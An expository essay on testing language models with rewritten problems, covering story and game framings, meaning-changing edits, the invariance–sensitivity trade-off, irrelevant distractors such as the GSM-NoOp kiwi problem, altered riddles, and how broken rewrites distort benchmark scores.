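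Another of their games, the Prisoner's Delight, avoids the difficulty. Both players get 10 points if both choose C and 2 if both choose D. If the choices differ, the one who chose C gets 3 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other player does, C is better for both the player's own score and the combined score, so neither goal can justify choosing D. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 always chose C in both stories, but GPT-3.5 chose it in only 19% of the business runs and 43% of the runs between friends. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 preferred D because it would earn 2 points, which it took to be more than 3.

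### Fixing the goal

A fairer test of the story would keep the goal fixed. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told GPT-5.2 to maximise its own payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and changed only the description of the game. The model cooperated more when the two actions were called "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" than when they had their usual names. A model told to maximise its payoff has no reason to act on the moral judgement in these labels. The extra cooperation may not have been a mistake, however, because cooperating can raise a player's payoff when the same players meet repeatedly. When two copies of the model played each other, the moral wording also raised their average payoff.

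Some retellings change behaviour less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) takes a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund and presents it as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions. The paper concludes that the story left the core behaviour largely unchanged, but this fits the other model, o1-mini, less well. Its share of free riders, who leave the contributing to others, fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

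Some studies deliberately change the social facts. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, play a hospital manager who can send a batch of supplies to another hospital or keep it. The payoffs always form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in one version a shared regional arrangement covers both hospitals, and in the other each hospital has its own. Greiche and colleagues predicted that the models would send the supplies more often under the shared arrangement. They consider this appropriate because an institution can give a manager duties that the payoff table leaves out. They also wrote each version in four formats, which should not affect the models' choices.

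When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, Sol's probability of sending the supplies was 78 to 93% under the shared arrangement and at most 0.1% under separate ones in all four formats. Terra was less consistent. With separate arrangements and an explicit duty to follow the local procedure, its probability was below 1% in three formats but 89.9% in the fourth, which mostly rearranged the clauses of the first. This light paraphrase affected Terra about as much as a change of arrangement did. No independent raters checked that the four formats meant the same, but the wording gives little reason for such a jump.

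Detective games come closer to coding problems because they have a correct solution. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigations with the same four stages and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. The player traces a disease in one, an IT fault in another and a jewel thief in the third. Across 1,890 sessions, the three models tested talked most in the medical story, read most in the IT story and ran the most tests in the crime story.

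These habits might have made sense if each story kept its best clues in a different place. In the IT story, reading more went with greater success. But in the medical story, talking more went with less success in two of the three models. Testing more in the crime story also went with less success in two of the three. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were following stereotypes from their training data. The correlations are modest, about −0.3 where the paper gives figures, and a model that is already stuck may talk or test more as a result. Still, the goal and the available actions stayed the same across the three stories, so the change in behaviour is easier to attribute to the story here than it was in the game between friends.

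## Attacks that change the meaning

A careless retelling of the pair-counting problem can turn it into a matching problem, which changes the right answer from 3 to 1. Some researchers make changes like this on purpose. A meaning-changing attack is a small edit that changes a problem's meaning and makes the old answer wrong. It tests whether a solver notices a relevant change, while a faithful rewrite tests whether the solver can ignore irrelevant ones.

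### When to keep the answer and when to change it

The table sorts edits to the pair problem by whether they keep its meaning and its correct answer. In the original problem, three pairs in [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1] have a sum below 2.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | The numbers become salaries. The solver should still return 3. | This happens only when a known rule converts the answer, as with the re-lettered linguistics problems. The solver should return the converted answer. |
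| Meaning changed | The problem asks for sums above 3. The solver should return 3, but by counting different pairs. | The problem asks for sums above 2. The solver should return 5. |

Suppose a solver has memorised the standard program for this problem and writes it whenever a text mentions a list, pairs and a threshold. It gets every faithful rewrite right, because the memorised program still works. On this list, it even gets the question about sums above 3 right. Only the question about sums above 2 shows that the solver is relying on memory, because it returns 3 instead of 5.

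A solver confused by any new wording has the opposite weakness. It fails on the salaries, but it could pass a test of meaning-changing edits that checks only whether the answer changed.

The solver with the memorised program would pass the invariance tests, but it lacks sensitivity, the ability to change its answer when an edit changes the problem's meaning and correct answer. Researchers therefore need both edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it, preferably to the same problems, and must check that the solver's new answers are correct, not just different.

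### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call the two weaknesses oversensitivity and overstability. An image classifier is oversensitive if it changes its label after someone adds invisible noise to the image. A reading program is overstable if it treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same statement.

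Jia and Liang tested reading programs by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the question or its answer. They decided against paraphrasing the text, the natural way to test for oversensitivity, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which made reliable automatic paraphrasing difficult. One paragraph mentions that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one of the programs switched its answer from Elway to Dean. Across 16 programs, the average score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

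This program changed its answer when it should have kept it, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang instead attribute the error to overstability, because the program failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that shares some of the question's words. Both terms describe a suspected cause, which a researcher cannot determine from the wrong answer alone.

### How training for invariance can reduce sensitivity

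Efforts to cure oversensitivity can make a model overstable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show this for image classifiers. Let O(x) be the label that people give to an image x, and let f(x) be the model's label, which is correct for the original image. Someone then changes x into a nearby image x*, at a distance of at most ε. The model can go wrong in two ways:

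- it is too sensitive if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x);
- it is too invariant if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

A common defence trains the model to give the same label to every image within distance ε of a training image. This works only if distance reflects meaning, so that images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels. Suppose the nearest image with a different label is at distance 20 from a training image, and one with the same label is at distance 30. The model may still mislabel the image at 30 if ε is below 20, and raising ε to 30 teaches it to mislabel the image at 20.

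The same difficulty arises with the pair problem. Changing "below" to "above" replaces one word and changes the answer, while moving the problem to salaries replaces several words and keeps the answer the same. The version with the changed answer is therefore closer to the original by any measure that counts changed words.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone with such a measure and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image by finding the nearest example. The proof concerns classification, so it applies only loosely to open-ended problems, but it suggests that no simple similarity score can reliably show that a rewrite has kept the answer.

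The experiments use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. One tested model was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on the test set, even if someone changed every pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within such limits to look like other digits. The model agreed with people's labels on only 12% of them. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it applied to accuracy against the original labels, which no longer fitted the edited images.

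Invariance and sensitivity are compatible, since a perfect solver would have both. The conflict comes from training with a poor measure of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models on small rotations and shifts, which are known to preserve a digit's identity. These models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes in brightness still did worse than a model with no defence. Training language models on automatic rewrites could carry a similar risk, because every rewrite that changed the meaning but kept the old answer would teach the model to ignore the change.

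### Inverted problems with the old tests

Besides stories, games and domain shifts meant to preserve meaning, Roh and colleagues tried to reverse the objectives of their 100 coding problems. They used a "hard" template to request the opposite task from the rewriter, such as minimising instead of maximising, with updated examples. They used a "soft" template to request a light reversal that left the core logic alone, such as "non-decreasing" instead of "increasing". Even this can change the answer, because the list 1, 1, 2 is non-decreasing but not increasing. Some of the soft rewrites were complete inversions anyway.

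The hidden tests often kept the original answers. One problem is to count the passengers over 60 in a list of records. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the answer is 2. The inverted problem is to count the passengers aged 60 or younger, so the correct answer is 1, but the test still required 2.

| Solver | Condition in its program | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | age > 60 | 2 | Pass |
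| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | age ≤ 60 | 1 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-14B | age ≤ 60 | 1 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | age ≤ 60 | 1 | Fail |

The three solvers that followed the new text failed, and the one that ignored it passed. The same happened with a soft rewrite. The original problem is to add up the squares of the numbers whose position in a list divides the list's length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, these are the numbers in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the sum is 21. The rewrite uses the numbers whose positions do not divide the length, so the answer is 9. Llama 3.1 returned 9 and failed, while DeepSeek-14B returned 21 and passed.

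Another problem is to count pairs in which the first digit of one number and the last digit of a later number have no common factor above 1. For the list 30, 72, 9, 96, 82, seven pairs qualify under the original condition and the other three under the inverted one. The expected answer in Llama's test was 3. In the tests for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the expected answer for the same list was 0, which is wrong for either version.

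The overall scores are therefore very hard to interpret. Under hard negation, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95% to 42.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90% to 15%. But if the tests check for the old answers, a solver that follows every inversion correctly should score close to zero. Claude's lower score could mean that it followed the new text more often than Gemini or that it wrote worse programs. Claude's 15% is also inconsistent with its reported accuracy of 6.1% on easy problems, 2.0% on medium ones and 5.9% on hard ones, since no weighted average of those three figures gives 15%.

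Roh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and accept that the hard-negation scores do not reflect the models' ability to handle inverted objectives. They still conclude that negation exposes a blind spot in the models' reasoning. Some of the programs support this conclusion, but the scores do not. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest possible value of a quantity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program to find the largest. In another, the task was to remove the smallest number from each row of a grid and subtract the lowest of these from a score. Gemini's program subtracted the lowest but still removed the largest number from each row. A reader can see these mistakes without running any tests, though a few selected examples do not show how common they are.

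A fairer experiment would use a correct program for each version of the problem. Researchers could then sort the solvers' programs by whether they match the old task, the new one or neither. On the passenger test, programs in these groups would return 2, 1 or something else, respectively.

### Noise that models should ignore and words they should not

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deliberately kept the old tests to measure how often a model goes back to the familiar solution after an edit. They therefore treated a pass as a sign that the model had solved the original problem. They took 50 LeetCode problems, removed the worked examples so they could not contradict the edited text, and tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They applied up to ten successive edits of each of three kinds: deleting some of the text, replacing an ordinary word with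 an obscure technical one, and changing a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min".

They also repeated the edits with the neutral function name `solved` in the code that the model had to complete, because a descriptive name such as `countPairs` can reveal the original task. The table gives the approximate share of programs that still passed the original tests.

| Edit | Descriptive name | Neutral name |
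|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure term inserted | 56% | 46% |
| Pivotal word changed | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models ignore too much of a problem's wording. After a change to a pivotal word, only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests, and versions of the models built for longer reasoning did no better. The function name clearly mattered, and it may also have mattered in the passenger problem, where the original function is called `countSeniors`.

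The 54% doesn't measure the share of models that adapted correctly, because a program can also fail the old tests through a bug. Models failed about 8 to 15% of the problems even before any edit. Conversely, a model that solved the new problem correctly might still have passed the old tests. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words, and Ismailov and Asanova concede that some of the new problems may have been compatible with those tests.

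Their other edits are even less clear as tests of bad robustness. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. Replacing "characters" with "graphemes" (units of writing) doesn't change the number of segments, so a model that keeps its old program is still correct. Replacing it with "phonemes" (units of sound) makes the question nearly meaningless.

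When text was deleted from the prompt, the paper reports that 85% of programs still passed with 90% of the prompt gone. But according to its detailed description, each step deleted 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of them after ten steps. A model that works out the task from the remaining words and a descriptive name has also made a sensible guess, especially since the instructions required code and didn't allow it to ask a question.

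### Simple and hard edits in mathematics

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, avoided outdated answers by having 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and having other annotators check the new answers. Each problem received a simple edit, which keeps the original method working, and a hard edit, which makes it fail. Both edits change the answer, so a model that repeats the old answer will get both wrong, but a model that has memorised the method can still solve the simple version.

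In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. In 10 of the 120 possible groups, all three sit side by side, so the probability of this is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Any of the ten people can be second, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices succeed and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

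Most of the 18 models did about as well on the simple edits as on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple edits and 78.5% of the hard ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%.

The simple edits provide the clearest evidence of memorisation. After these edits, the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, one of the weaker models, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's public training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the separate test set. If the model had simply found edited problems harder, its accuracy would probably have fallen on both sets.

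The drop in performance on hard edits is more ambiguous, because an edit that makes the old method fail usually also makes the problem harder. Huang and colleagues told annotators to make these versions require harder problem-solving skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity.

To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorisation explained 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They use "memorisation" to mean applying a learned method or assumption without checking that it still fits. One example looks more like a failure to read the question than a mathematical error. The original problem asked for all solutions to an equation. When the altered version asked only for the smallest, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both.

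They also gave models the original problem and its solution before the hard version. This makes the old method more prominent without changing the difficulty of the hard problem. Large models solved many problems they had missed without the example, but they also failed many they had solved, so for most models the net gain was under five percentage points. Some of these reversals will have been due to chance, since Claude solved the round-table problem only half the time. But the losses were large enough to suggest that an old solution can mislead a model that is able to solve the new problem.

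The edited problems also show that similarity scores can identify a problem's source but barely indicate whether the old method still works. Huang and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to search all 279 original problems for the source of each edited one. The correct original nearly always ranked first, almost as reliably for the hard edits as for the simple ones.

### Familiar riddles without the trick

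Altered riddles avoid the main weakness of the hard mathematical edits, because removing a trick makes a riddle easier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that the horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

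| Solvers | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered versions much easier, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores. In about 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. A question such as "How is this possible?" does imply that something needs explaining, but people found the altered riddles easier despite reading the same wording.

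Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the original riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. One would expect this if models sometimes retrieve a stored answer.

Memorizing the riddles does not by itself cause the mistake, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the originals to 34.6% on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode and gave a one-sentence explanation, so the results do not show how they would do with more time to check the wording.

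*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. The paper also uses these two totals to compare ChatGPT with and without "thinking", but o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so the gain may reflect other differences between them.

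Wrong answers to some of these variants are harder to interpret than wrong answers to the altered cowboy riddle. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge and without getting any fur wet. The heat makes the familiar answer, that the river is frozen, implausible, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. The variant replaces one trick with another, so a model could notice the change and still miss the new answer.

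Models can also favor the usual answer when a question is not an edited version of a particular riddle. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby place when the purpose of the trip, such as washing the car, requires the car. Models averaged 40% on questions with unstated physical requirements of this kind.

### What "adversarial" can mean

Papers call many kinds of tests adversarial. The word can refer to how someone found an input, how hard the input is or what its author intends. These differences affect what a score means.

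Some inputs are found by searching for ones that make a particular model fail. One of Jia and Liang's methods, AddSent, tries several added sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Another, AddAny, repeatedly swaps words in a nonsense sequence to make a correct answer less likely. It cut the average score of four models from about 75% to under 7%. A third method, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen sentence without testing it on the model. One of the stronger models scored 80.0% on the original paragraphs, 46.9% with the random sentence and 34.2% with the worst one.

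Searching for an edit that causes an error raises the measured failure rate even for a solver that the edits do not affect. If a solver has an independent 10% chance of error on each attempt, it has about a 41% chance of making at least one error in five attempts. Jia and Liang saw a similar effect in people. Their score fell from 92.6% to 79.5% when the researchers kept the worst result, but only to 89.2% when they used a sentence chosen at random. A searched attack therefore estimates a solver's worst performance rather than the usual performance that a random edit estimates.

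Other tests are adversarial only in that their creators expect them to be difficult for models. The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* and the altered riddles are examples, because people wrote one fixed version of each and gave it to every model.

An input can also be adversarial because someone intends harm. Jailbreaks and injected instructions, which an attacker hides in material the model will read, are adversarial in this sense even if nobody has tuned them to a particular model.

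Roh and colleagues used fixed templates to produce their stories, games and domain shifts, although they call these perturbations adversarial. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite the problems but did not test alternative rewrites on the solvers to select the most damaging. The scores therefore measure how solvers handle typical rewrites from those templates, and a search for the worst story could produce much lower scores.

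## Irrelevant details and hidden conditions

Some rewrites add a sentence to the original question. Others replace a stated number with a small calculation that produces it. Researchers often treat both changes as harmless because they don't intend either to affect the answer, but each can change what the solver has to do.

### A promise about the input

A distractor is information that a writer adds to a problem, intending it not to affect the answer. For one set of rewrites, Roh and colleagues told the rewriter to add "irrelevant but realistic constraints" to each coding problem. Their example is a statement that the input is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. They call such constraints logically inert.

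The list in the pair-counting problem, [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1], is not a palindrome, so it violates the new constraint. A solver can safely ignore the constraint, because a program that works for every list also works for palindromes. But a program that relies on it could read only the first half of the list and mirror it. That program would treat the list as [-1, 1, 2, 1, -1] and return 7 instead of 3. It would fail the hidden tests, which come from the original problem, even though it is correct for every input that the text allows.

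Few programmers would take that shortcut, but they would be more likely to rely on a promise that the list is sorted. A solver that counts the pairs by sorting the list and working inward from both ends could then skip the sorting, and its program would return 4.

Such a constraint narrows the problem, so every correct program for the original is also correct for the rewrite, but a program that is correct for the rewrite may be wrong for the original. The rewrite is therefore a fair test only if the hidden tests satisfy the new constraint.

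Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge how well their rewrites preserved the original logic. Rewrites that added distracting constraints averaged 3.82 out of 10, the lowest score of the five kinds meant to preserve it. On the judge's scale, 4 to 5 means major logical shifts and 1 to 3 means that the core task has changed, so the score is hard to reconcile with calling the additions "logically inert". But it may exaggerate the damage, because the judge also had to check that the constraints were logically identical, and even a harmless addition fails that check.

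The accuracy figures are too inconsistent to settle the matter. The paper reports that with the added constraints, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy rose by 6 points overall but fell by at least 10 points on easy, medium and hard problems alike, which is impossible. It also reports 11 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the constrained version but not the original, although the model's 95% accuracy on the originals leaves only five unsolved. Roh and colleagues suggest that the constraints made implicit assumptions explicit. If so, the constraints were not inert, because they gave the solver useful information.

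### Oliver's kiwis

The best-known test of distractors uses grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in these problems. They also built a set called GSM-NoOp by adding statements that seem relevant but should not affect the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but when asked for the total, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

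Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight worked examples before each question. When the examples were versions of the same problem without the distractor, most of the loss remained. When they were other GSM-NoOp problems, whose solutions ignored the added statement, Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the models turned statements into operations by matching patterns from their training data, without understanding the statements.

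The Los Angeles Times presented the result to the general public as evidence that AI cannot think. Its article, *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024), repeated the researchers' supposition that schoolchildren are much better at spotting irrelevant details. But children have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, found that models given nonsensical problems often calculate with whatever numbers the problems contain. According to the review, students make the same errors, and probably more of them.

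### Why mention the small ones?

Mirzadeh and colleagues hold that a solver that understands the problem should ignore the remark about size, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The opposing view is that a reader has good reason to think the remark matters.

This objection draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people interpret each other by assuming that speakers are cooperating. If someone invited to dinner replies "I have an exam tomorrow", the other person takes this as a refusal, since the reply would otherwise be irrelevant. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists Grice's four maxims: give neither too little nor too much information, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. A reader who expects the kiwi problem to follow these maxims will look for a reason why it mentions the five small kiwis, such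 as that small kiwis don't count. The word "but" also suggests that there is a reason, because it presents their size as qualifying the number picked.

A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), made this objection in the month the paper appeared. Its author gave ChatGPT the kiwi problem with a note that it came from an intelligence test, and that such tests can include irrelevant information to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190. This was a single conversation, and the note nearly gives away the trick.

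The objection makes 185 understandable but not correct. Readers may expect a remark to have a purpose, but that does not entitle them to invent one, and nothing in the text suggests that Oliver throws the small kiwis away. School problems also have their own conventions, which the worked examples should have made clear, since their solutions ignore the distractors. But the objection is much stronger for some other distractors.

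### Auditing the distractors

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write 945 new distractors in the same style. They then had GPT-5.5 sort these as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classed only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

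On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited problems it fell by 0 to 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current in 2024, so better models cannot fully explain the difference, most of which came from the choice of distractors.

Some of the rejected distractors change the answer. One adds that officials reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and ruled them two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This should lower the points total by three, but the answer key leaves the total unchanged. By contrast, one of the accepted distractors mentions a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller order.

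The audit may be biased because a language model classified the distractors as relevant or irrelevant. It may have excluded those that confuse language models, which are the most likely to expose a failure. A second auditor, Opus, kept 36% of the distractors, while the first kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Accuracy did not fall significantly on either selection, but with a sample of 117, the test could miss a real loss of a few points.

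Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by making the irrelevance provable. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) uses chains of rules and adds distractor rules that are logically disjoint from the chain. If a solver has to get from A to C through "if A then B" and "if B then C", the rule "if P then Q" cannot help or interfere. *DAGGER* (2026) does something similar with word problems, where some distractors give numbers for the same kind of object but attach them to a different person or setting.

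Other recent results are mixed. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost accuracy as the number of distractors rose from one to four. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 stayed at about 90% accuracy or higher in runs with distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined attention in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text. The model attended far more to the distractors when it answered wrongly. It may have failed to filter out noise, or it may have taken the added statement to be relevant.

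### Distractors written to suggest a wrong answer

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, searched for distractors that cause errors. For each multiple-choice question, they told the rewriter to write a sentence that subtly makes a wrong option seem plausible. A solver answered the new question five times. They kept the question if all five answers were wrong. Otherwise, the search could add more sentences. On a sample of questions, these distractors lowered the average accuracy of seven models from 84.3% to 32.3%. Distractors written in one pass, without the search, lowered it only to 77.4%.

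Five students compared 800 of the rewritten questions with the originals. Depending on the dataset, they judged 87 to 94% equivalent in meaning and 91 to 99% to have the same answer. Changed answers therefore cannot explain most of the loss. On the dataset with the lowest ratings, they could account for about 9 points of GPT-4o-mini's 64-point drop in accuracy.

But the students saw both versions, so they could tell which sentences were new and discount them, while the models were given only the rewrite. One original question is about how drinking coffee affects growth, and the correct option is that it doesn't. The rewrite adds that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth. This is relevant evidence, and Phi-3.5-mini used it, choosing the option that coffee prevents people from growing taller. Another question is "What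 is the best medicine?" After two sentences about healing and patience were added, GPT-4o switched from "depends on the condition" to "Time is the best medicine", which is a sensible reply if the passage is about folk wisdom.

Other errors are harder to excuse. One question asks for the most recent US president who was never *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. The added sentences say only that leaders' legacies cause debate and that *Time* has recognised many influential people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the original question correctly with Gerald Ford, but after the sentences were added it falsely stated that Ford was chosen in 1974 and concluded that every president had been chosen.

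Huang, Wang and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant details, which changed accuracy by less than 3 points. This counts against the idea that models only need to know the conventions of the test, though a model could follow the instruction and still consider the caffeine sentence relevant. Training worked better, raising Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 19.5% to 68.0% on new questions of the same kind. The model may have learned to ignore irrelevant details, or only to avoid whichever option the extra sentences favour.

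### Twenty-five lights

A rewrite can also keep the answer but hide one of the facts needed to reach it. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in two ways. "Scenario grounding" turns a problem into a realistic story that states every condition. "Complexity scaling" also replaces some conditions with small sub-problems. For example, instead of stating that there are 25 indicator lights, the problem might state that the lights form 300 different pairs.

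The number of lights is the same. Each of n lights can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so

n(n − 1)/2 = 300, which gives n² − n − 600 = 0, or (n − 25)(n + 24) = 0.

The number of lights cannot be negative, so n is 25. The rest of the original solution is unchanged, but the solver first has to know or derive the formula for pairs and solve the equation.

Cao and colleagues defend such changes by arguing that real problems often give quantities indirectly. That is a good reason to test them, but a lower score does not show that the story confused the solver. Suppose a solver gets 90% of the story versions right when they state every number, and 95% of the sub-problems right on their own. If the errors are independent, it should get only 85.5% of the combined problems right. Accuracy fell further on most of the versions with hidden conditions, but part of that fall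 is due to the extra step.

Hiding a condition can also change it. One original problem involves counting the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, none greater than 3⁶ = 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the rewrite, the numbers are drones' step counts, which must remain "below a certain threshold" that is a power of 3. A count of 250 is allowed and 2,000 is not, so the threshold must be 729. But "below" excludes 729 itself, which the original allows.

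This changes the answer. The original has 885,735 triples, which leaves a remainder of 735. Of those triples, 4,131 have 729 in any given position, 27 in any two given positions, and 1 in all three. The rewrite therefore excludes 3 × 4,131 − 3 × 27 + 1 = 12,313 triples, leaving 873,422 and a remainder of 422. A solver that follows the rewrite exactly will get a different answer from the original, even though three experts reviewed the benchmark's problems for equivalence.

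### Sorting the cases

To classify a rewrite, one can check in order what it preserves. It is a changed problem if the correct answer changes and there is no known rule to convert it, or if the text no longer permits the inputs used in the tests. It is an extended problem if the answer holds but the solver must derive something that the original stated. If the answer and all the original facts remain, the rewrite is faithful when no reasonable reading lets the added material affect the answer, and ambiguous otherwise.

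| Change | What it does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that the list is a palindrome, with the old tests | Narrows the permitted inputs | Changed problem |
| "At most 729" becomes "below 729" | Alters a condition and the answer | Changed problem |
| Three of Qasim's baskets become two-pointers | Alters the points total | Changed problem |
| "25 lights" becomes "lights that form 300 pairs" | Adds a step and a formula | Extended problem |
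| Five kiwis are smaller than average | Invites a reader to leave them out | Ambiguous |
| Caffeine may affect bone density | Offers evidence for another option | Ambiguous |
| A discount applies only to larger orders | Adds a fact that cannot affect the price | Faithful, with a distractor |

Ambiguous problems can still be informative if researchers record which wrong answer a solver gives. An answer of 185 kiwis means the solver probably left out the small ones, while 146 means it did not double Friday's number.

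## How to check that a rewrite kept the meaning

Three experts reviewed the drone problem, and it still went into the benchmark with "below" where the original had "at most". Errors like this matter because the tests count them against the solver. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of original problems, and 7% of the rewrites are broken, which means that the new text no longer matches the expected answer. If the model fails every broken rewrite and is as good as before on the others, its accuracy is

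0.95 × (1 − 0.07) = 0.8835.

It falls from 95% to about 88%, although the model's ability has not changed.

Under the same assumptions, broken rewrites explain all of a fall in accuracy from c to r if their share is 1 − r/c. This is about 5% for a fall from 95% to 90%, but 44% for a fall from 90% to 50%. A few broken rewrites can therefore explain a small fall but not a large one. They also make strong models look more fragile than weak ones, because a 7% share of broken rewrites lowers accuracy by 6.65 points for a model that starts at 95% but by only 1.4 points for one that starts at 20%. The calculation assumes that rewrites break equally often on easy and hard problems. It is also a worst case, since a solver may pass a broken rewrite by recognising the original task.

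### Templates and untouched tests

The simplest way to avoid broken rewrites is to make only changes whose effect is known in advance. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the characters' names in 341 of the GSM8K word problems and changes the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change affects the arithmetic, but a random new name can clash with the rest of the text. If "Tom" becomes "Anna" and a later "he" stays, a reader may think "he" is someone else. Even these simple changes therefore needed a further check, and the researchers discarded pairs in which a change made the problem ambiguous.

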